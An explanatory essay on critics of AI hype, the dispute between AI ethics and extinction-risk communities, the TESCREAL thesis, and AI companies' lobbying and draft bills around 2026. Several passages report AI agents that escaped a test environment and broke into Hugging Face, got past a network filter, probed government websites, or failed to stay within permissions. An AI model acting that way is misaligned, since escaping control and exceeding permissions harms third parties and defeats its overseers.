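# Critics of AI hype and the case for pragmatic AI governance

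## Who are the critics of AI hype, and what do they object to?

Critics of AI hype are researchers, journalists and campaigners who think public claims about artificial intelligence go far beyond the evidence. They object both to forecasts that AI will soon cure most diseases and end scarcity and to forecasts that it may soon kill everyone. Many of them think both kinds of forecast credit the technology with abilities it lacks, and that the debate between the two distracts from the harm AI systems cause today. Some also propose that governments treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology and regulate it mostly with tools they already have. The critics disagree about a good deal, including how capable AI is and whether extinction deserves any attention.

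### The terms

*AI hype* means claims about what AI can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence. *Present harms* are injuries that AI systems or their makers are already causing to identifiable people, such as a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Most arguments for existential risk from AI rely on two further ideas. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Recursive self-improvement* is a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the idea that this loop would accelerate, with the machine improving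 itself faster as it gets smarter, until it passes some threshold and leaves people behind almost at once.

### Two research communities

"AI safety" and "AI ethics" sound like two names for one subject, but the communities that use them grew up apart.

The safety community began outside the universities. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces its ideas to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and links them to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do the most good with the resources they have and that took a special interest in threats to humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wider public. Researchers with ties to the movement later founded both OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, according to Reporter.gr's *AI*, a Greek account of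 Washington Post reporting. Evan Hubinger's career illustrates the community's rise. In 2022, while working at a little-known nonprofit, he told an audience that an AI that believed it could kill us would simply do so, and hardly anyone noticed. By September 2026 he led a team at Anthropic, and a similar warning from him drew tens of millions of views.

The ethics community started from evidence that automated systems treat people unequally. Timnit Gebru became known for research on racial and social bias in AI, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific publication, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. Researchers in this tradition mostly study how companies, police forces and employers use existing systems. Safety researchers spend more time on what a future system might do against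 its makers' wishes. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* mentions in passing that both groups favour regulation, a point overlooked in the polemics.

### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the extinction statement

The critics' best-known phrase comes from the paper behind the dispute at Google, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It examines large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text which words tend to follow others. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) describes a "stochastic parrot" as something that has learned to repeat whatever is most probable in a conversation without understanding any of it. The 2021 paper, which does not discuss human extinction, warns about the energy that training consumes, the prejudices that models absorb from the web, and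 readers' tendency to imagine a mind behind any fluent text.

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the two communities clashed the following spring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with backing from Elon Musk, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Some press accounts misreported this as a call for an immediate halt to all AI development. In a line quoted by New Lines Magazine, the signatories asked, "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" They also warned of disinformation and job losses, and cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support.

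In a statement a few days after the letter, the critics agreed with some of its requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but rejected its framing. They argued that harm comes from the people and companies that build and deploy automated systems, and that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from them. They asked for rules requiring companies to disclose synthetic output and document their training data.

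In May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, made the case in one sentence, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. That summer Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at Gebru's institute, replied in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They said the real threat was discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and wage theft through management software, and they denied that language models can reason.

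Bender and Hanna also made a narrower complaint about evidence. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but the company would not describe that data, so outsiders could not check the claim. They added that people who fear extinction from AI then cited such research as proof of the machines' growing power. This complaint does not depend on the denial that accompanies it, because a claim nobody can test is weak evidence even if it is true.

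In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opened a different line of criticism with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accepted that AI could match electricity or the internet in its effects, but rejected treating it as a separate species, a habit they found in both utopian and dystopian writing. By the end of that year, events seemed to favour the critics. Investors worried about a bubble, many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, and, according to Obsolete, people who warned of extinction were on the defensive.

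### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes the thread at length, including a sentence that anticipates the critics: "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon claimed that executives play down their fears to the press and admit them in private.

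The thread had more than 150 million views within two days. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon had left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and that he said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about a superintelligence emerging from recursive self-improvement, for which Anthropic had no adequate plan. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win.

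All of this is good evidence of what AI developers believe, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about language models, accepted it as such in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He also defended Coxon against attacks on his character. But he saw less reason to think that staff at these companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field, and he complained that neither Coxon nor anyone else had shown how a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill every human.

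Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He argued that AI had been speeding up the work of building AI since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident suggested a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He still thought that the 2023 pause "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reported that Altman and Musk said they agreed with him.

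The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November and set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most capable models in general. Amodei again rejected a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree. At one end, companies have for years used models for tasks such as writing code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. To prevent it, his speed limit would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody may use a significantly more capable model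 to improve future ones. According to Parekh's (2026) news summary in *AI*, Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait on its own and to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The first replies came from people who fear extinction, and they found Amodei's offer too small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the coming acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. His figures come from the group's own model, whose results he considers highly uncertain. Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrected the slower speed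 to 85 km/h.

Critics of AI hype had been responding to the warnings since September, and they disputed the premise. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read the warnings as a demand for unprecedented investment. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, described a subculture that believes it is building a machine god, and offered anxious readers a list of books and films. In remarks that Prospect reported, Bender also lamented how that news cycle determined who counted as an expert. She said interviewers were credulous towards industry insiders, whether they promised wonders or disaster, and ignored the critics or labelled them sceptics.

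This put the critics at odds with politicians who might otherwise have been their allies. Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, and that Sanders renewed the call in November after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Bender and Hanna discussed the US elections in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), the 16 November episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They thought voters had rejected AI boosters and new data centres, and that leading Democrats had taken this as a reason to move closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" groups. Other writers on the left thought the dismissal was too easy. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*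 mocked the insiders' probability estimates but also warned that "I don't buy it" was a reflex that appealed to what readers already assumed.

### Four positions

The table separates the main positions. It simplifies them, and the last row covers people whom the others would not accept as colleagues.

| Who | What AI can do | Extinction through AI | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender, Hanna, Gebru | Produces plausible text without understanding it; superintelligence is a fantasy | No good evidence for it | Firm rules on present harms and corporate power |
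| Narayanan, Kapoor | Will transform work on the scale of electricity, over decades | Worth studying; probability estimates are too unreliable to guide policy | Ordinary governance, with special attention to fully automated AI research |
| Marcus | Language models fall short of the claims for them; superintelligence will presumably come one day | Not by 2030; other grave risks are real | Strong safety rules, including review before release |
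| Political opponents of regulation, such as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan | A technology worth accelerating; human-level AI is not imminent | A mistaken story | Few new restrictions |

People often call Narayanan an AI sceptic, but he rejects the label. "We're not AI skeptics," he said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, where he also called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad that people study them. In a July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he claimed only that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" some break occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In a note that September, he denied that Anthropic's figures on how much research it delegates to its models point to an intelligence explosion. But he argued that a fully closed loop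 of AI research could break human oversight and is a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. Amodei drew a similar line two months later, although the two men expect very different futures.

Marcus is skeptical of the technology and also favors strict rules. He signed the 2023 pause letter, and in May of that year he urged the US Senate to require a safety review, similar to drug approval, before companies release AI systems widely. By 2026 he had come to think that a decade of extinction talk had mainly made the leading AI companies richer, but he still called Coxon's account of the thinking inside them "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted by Talking Points Memo.

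Political opponents of regulation use the critics' language for a different purpose. In December 2025 Obsolete quoted Sacks, a venture capitalist turned Trump administration AI adviser, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do whatever people can, "a distraction". The same word appears in the print title of Bender and Hanna's Scientific American article, "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction", but they wanted regulators to focus on discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. The camp that Obsolete associates with Sacks and Krishnan worries that AI is moving too slowly and that regulation will stifle it. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official similarly dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop".

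## Do the promise of utopia and the warning of extinction rest on the same assumptions?

Bender and Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that the promise of utopia and the warning of extinction rest on the same assumptions. Bender repeated the argument to El Español in 2026, saying that the story in which AI kills everyone is the same as the story in which it solves all our problems. Both present the technology as inevitable and imminent, and both assume that companies have built all-powerful machines or are about to. The press then asks only whether the machines will be good or bad. Bender considers the whole story a fiction that helps sell the product.

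Critics of AI hype argue, roughly, that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both assume that companies can build a machine far more capable than any human. Both groups expect it within years and doubt that anyone can stop it. If these assumptions are right, the builders know more about the future than anyone else, so the rest of us should listen to them. The debate then narrows, the critics say, to whether the machine or its owner will be kind, and people stop asking whether the product works or whether anybody should be building it.

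Gebru described that last step more bluntly in a November 2026 interview with Gil Duran, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She hears a coded message that utopia will follow if "the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control the machine god, and the apocalypse will follow if anyone else does. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than about climate change. He answered, she said, that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Musk went on to found an AI company, and in a clip in Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, he predicts an AI smarter than any human within a year or so.

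### How well the description fits

The utopian half of the argument has decent textual support. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. In about a thousand words, Altman places humanity at "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity". Amodei writes about ten thousand words and imagines the defeat of most diseases, a doubling of the human lifespan and an "eternal 1991" in which liberal democracy has won permanently.

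Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays. Each man says he is not a prophet but still predicts the future. Each places artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a long history of progress, so that its arrival looks like the next stage. Each concedes risks, but within an optimistic frame. And each makes firms like his own central to the good outcome without presenting them as businesses. The essays hardly mention futures in which someone else governs the technology or it develops at a different pace. Since the two companies compete and have reason to sound different, Barkett suspects that the shared pattern comes from the position they have in common.

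Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. Some of the rhetorical moves are also weak evidence, because almost any executive writing hopefully about a risky product would concede the risks and then move on. The appeal to historical progress is the stronger finding because it makes a choice look like something that simply happens, which is Bender's complaint.

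The best-known text on extinction fits this pattern less well. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky thinks that with our current understanding nobody can program an AGI that won't wipe out humanity. He shares Altman's belief that AGI is possible, and has organised his life around the prospect. But the "If" in the title and his call for an indefinite pause in research suggest he thinks people can still stop it.

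Bender's word "inevitable" therefore describes only some of the people who warn of extinction. It fits company leaders who build AI while warning about it, including Amodei, who still called a pause infeasible in November 2026, but not Yudkowsky or the politicians who want to ban superintelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, tries to cover both groups by arguing that the threat of apocalypse drives people to build superintelligence first, whatever temporary stops they have called for. That is a fair account of Musk, who backed the 2023 pause letter's publisher and now competes with OpenAI, but Yudkowsky isn't trying to build superintelligence first.

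### Criti-hype

If both sides do share the premises of power and imminence, Lee Vinsel's 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* suggests why that is a problem. Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but treats what they predict as bad instead of good. Such criticism depends on the hype and adds to it. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode, applied the idea to AI, and its hosts admitted that their own site often favored this kind of criticism.

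*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation in the United States, uses the example of "emotion AI", which companies sell as software that can tell what people feel. A campaigner who accepts that claim will worry about mass emotional manipulation. A law written to prevent such manipulation may do nothing for someone who loses a job offer because the software misread her face, since she was harmed by a product that doesn't work as advertised. The paper contrasts these "wishful worries" with "actual agonies", and reports that early drafts of the EU's AI Act concentrated on wishful worries until advocates redirected the legislation.

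The example works because there are good reasons to doubt that the software can read emotions. Calling extinction warnings criti-hype assumes that we have equally good reasons to dismiss superintelligence, which is disputed. The word describes the mistake of accepting inflated claims, so applying it doesn't show that the claims are inflated. In 1940, people who hoped for atomic power and people who feared atomic bombs both correctly assumed that a chain reaction was possible.

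Bender claims that hopeful and fearful forecasts share premises about the power of AI, which is largely true. She also claims that those premises are fantasy, but this needs separate support because it depends on what the systems can do, not on whether both kinds of forecast share them.

Computer scientist Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) makes the second claim. He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that larger language models won't get there, and that recursive self-improvement is a way of discussing science fiction without technical detail. But he thinks that people sincerely believe in superintelligence, and that this belief can cause real harm even if it is false. On his account, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because the company was desperate for progress on a hacking test that it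 saw as a milestone toward superintelligence. He fears "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His evidence that the believers are sincere comes partly from unnamed sources connected to the companies, though, so outsiders can't check it any better than they can check Coxon's account.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, offer a historical explanation for why people who disagree about whether AI will save us or kill us share so many premises. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they argue that seven overlapping ideologies inspired the race to build AGI, and they call the bundle TESCREAL after the ideologies' initials. Their central claim, stated in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute, DAIR, is that the project has its roots in "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", which sought to improve humanity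 by controlling who has children. They argue that that tradition's prejudices survive among AGI's builders, who produce systems that harm marginalised groups and use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

The table follows a digest of the paper on the website Globaia.

| Ideology | Central belief | Evidence that Gebru and Torres give |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to redesign their bodies and minds | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, led the British Eugenics Society |
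| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | Leading figures ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list in 1996 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will cause a rupture in history | Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, wanted to create "transhuman AGI" |
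| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | A preoccupation with IQ among members |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for people that depended partly on IQ |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ possible future digital people |

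The evidence is strongest for Huxley. A text from the University of Fribourg also describes him as an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism, and quotes him telling a symposium in 1962 that civilization was "becoming dysgenic". He coined the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, before he was president of the society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur in a message to the old mailing list. Torres called the apology perfunctory in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. The story of the IQ score relies on Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who said that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points.

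These facts support the claim that some founders of these movements held ugly views and that an old fascination with ranking minds carried over into the movements. They are much weaker evidence of what a typical AI researcher believes in 2026. Globaia itself cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies accepts all of the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

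### Replies to the thesis

The most thorough published reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan first concedes that people with opposing views on AI can share many assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for the deaths of sick children, yet both believe that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take voting for granted. Seeing this shared background does teach an outsider something. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while, according to Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams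 and Nightmares*.

Brennan objects that Torres treats effective altruism's intellectual background as a set of beliefs that all its members hold. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Brennan also argues that most people who worry about AI do so because they think it may kill people alive today, not because they multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives, as Torres suggests. In Brennan's view, Torres and the longtermists mostly disagree about a factual question, whether AI might end humanity in 30 years. People who think it might will work on AI, while others will worry more about the climate.

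I find no good answer to that in the genealogy, 

which concerns where the beliefs came from and leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Torres's own politics make the point awkward, because Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Brennan is less convincing when accusing Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, having just allowed that Torres may have overstated the case, and the essay hardly touches the evidence about eugenics.

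Other replies came from the left. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) features James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt. In an essay on "the attack on TESCREAL", they accept some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elites but compare the thesis to a conspiracy theory, and point out that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of secular millenarianism to twentieth-century arguments about Christian theology. Even if that history is correct, it doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, just as the link to Huxley doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true.

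Judging a claim by its origin is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University take care to avoid it when they write about the critics. They argue that academics and artists have strong motives to believe the worst of AI, since it threatens their work and status. But they add that these motives don't show the critics are wrong, and they go on to examine the arguments themselves.

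### Who counts as an expert?

The complaint about expertise is stronger. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a political scramble, and dismaying that so few journalists examined where the claims came from. He said they assumed that "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best". When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames an industry that has spent years promoting the myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand.

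An engineer at Anthropic knows things outsiders don't, such as how the company trains its models and where its safeguards fail. But Marcus's doubt about how much such people know outside their own field applies to a number like Hubinger's. The number is an informed person's opinion, and reporters should present it that way and ask how he arrived at it.

Ball's own choice of experts needs the same scrutiny. He notes that very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious. But a system could escape human control without being conscious, so their view doesn't affect the main argument for extinction. The warning would still be heard without industry insiders in the studio, since Yudkowsky and Soares run a research institute and Hinton left Google in 2023. Outsiders have interests too. Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who said that asking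 academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber.

Gebru told Duran that when she says magical machine gods don't exist, reporters ask her how she knows, and she replies that she is the wrong person to ask. She has a point about evidence, because Altman has written that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", and it is up to him to show why. But if a company does build a system that its own staff think could kill people, it should also have to show that it can control that system. Yudkowsky and Bender could both accept that rule, though Yudkowsky would expect every company to fail the test and Bender would expect no such system to be built.

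## Who gains when AI companies warn of catastrophe?

In his Jacobin essay, Seymour asked why Anthropic would let a senior employee like Hubinger announce that its technology might kill everyone. Critics have offered three answers: that the warnings attract investors, that they help companies get the rules they want, and that they shift the blame for accidents from the maker to the machine. Each answer needs its own evidence, because a company could gain in one of these ways while losing in another.

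### Advertising to investors

Seymour's own answer is mostly about money. A technology that could destroy humanity sounds powerful enough to deserve a huge share of society's resources, so a frightening forecast can raise funds as well as a hopeful one. He also thinks the fear gives companies a reason to build, since careless ones will get there first if the careful ones stop. None of this requires anybody to lie, and Seymour doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. He had been harsher in an earlier post on X, where he called the warnings "a PR game", according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply to such critics by Leigh Phillips.

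The companies were raising money while they warned of catastrophe. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* sets their forecasts beside fundraising on a historic scale, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning stock-market listings. At the end of September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. But its revenue was also growing fast, which would have raised the valuation without any talk of extinction. At most, the timing suggests that the warnings hadn't deterred investors.

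The warnings are a terrible pitch to customers. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave that will paralyse the whole family and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of wiping out the human race. These numbers resemble industry leaders' own estimates. Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2 percent, and Amodei has repeatedly given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

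Smith's joke doesn't quite answer Seymour, because a warning that frightens customers may still appeal to investors. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, argues that Altman's warnings about lost jobs persuaded investors that they shouldn't miss the boom, and also fed the public backlash against data centres. His argument works better for warnings about jobs than for warnings about extinction. Investors can work out where revenue will come from if AI replaces millions of workers, but extinction would bring them no returns.

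David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that the story of AI risk as a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concern was decades old and he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In the same testimony, on openparliament.ca, he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. His history refutes only the strongest version of the charge, that the companies invented the fear, because they could still use an old fear to advertise.

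Some of the people who warn of catastrophe have given up or risked money or jobs to do so. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI that year, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, according to Fortune (2026). None of them could count on a large audience, either. Jan Leike's resignation message from OpenAI in 2024, which Fortune calls nearly identical to Coxon's, drew only 6.1 million views.

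AI companies have also held back their own work after safety problems. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

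An unreleased model earns nothing, so these decisions are better evidence of real concern than any essay. But the concern is narrower than extinction. OpenAI also had to think about lawsuits, investigators and customers who don't want software that breaks into other people's computers. Those worries would justify a pause even if nobody at the company believed in superintelligence.

### Shaping the rules

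Gebru thinks the companies' main gain is political. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes her as saying that tech leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this *regulatory capture*, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain.

The term covers two opposite strategies. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established firms favour strict rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them. Gebru worries about firms that want rules too weak to change anything.

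Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

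| Channel of influence | Interviews, of 17 | An example from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding university labs, which also depend on industry's computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
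| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed whether companies might use regulation against competitors. Two of the three doubted it, and one of these argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts also thought companies had not yet captured US policy.

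The sample is small and not random, and people more easily name an item when it is on a list in front of them. The counts therefore record what informed people suspected in early 2024 and can't measure how much influence anyone had. They still cast doubt on the idea that companies capture policy by talking about extinction, because the agenda-setting that the experts described consisted largely of arguments against regulation. One expert said that industry figures promote "builders" who supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a darker account of the situation two years later, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

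Much of the industry's lobbying also suggests that AI companies are not using fear of extinction to shut out rivals, since it opposes the laws that this fear inspired. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments that opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, concedes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors.

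Anthropic is the harder case because it has asked for binding rules. It backed SB 53, a later California bill that made large developers publish safety policies and report incidents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In June 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in an article quoted in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its own bill.

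CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* outlines the bill. Developers would have to test their most capable models, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal judge's order. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill followed proposals Anthropic had published earlier in the year.

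The published proposals would do little to shut out small rivals. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules bind only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The suspicion that Anthropic wants weak rules is better supported. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In June, the federal government had also forced Anthropic to suspend its own most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The proposed limits on federal agencies would probably make such a suspension harder to repeat.

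Amodei objected to the 2025 ban partly because it offered no federal policy to replace the state laws. The draft does offer one, so he can defend it without contradicting himself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House.

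Anthropic may also influence other people's bills. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on bipartisan legislation, and AI companies and advocacy groups commented on the text before it was public, according to Semafor. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Even if the report is accurate, this would count as capture only if Anthropic was holding out for worse rules.

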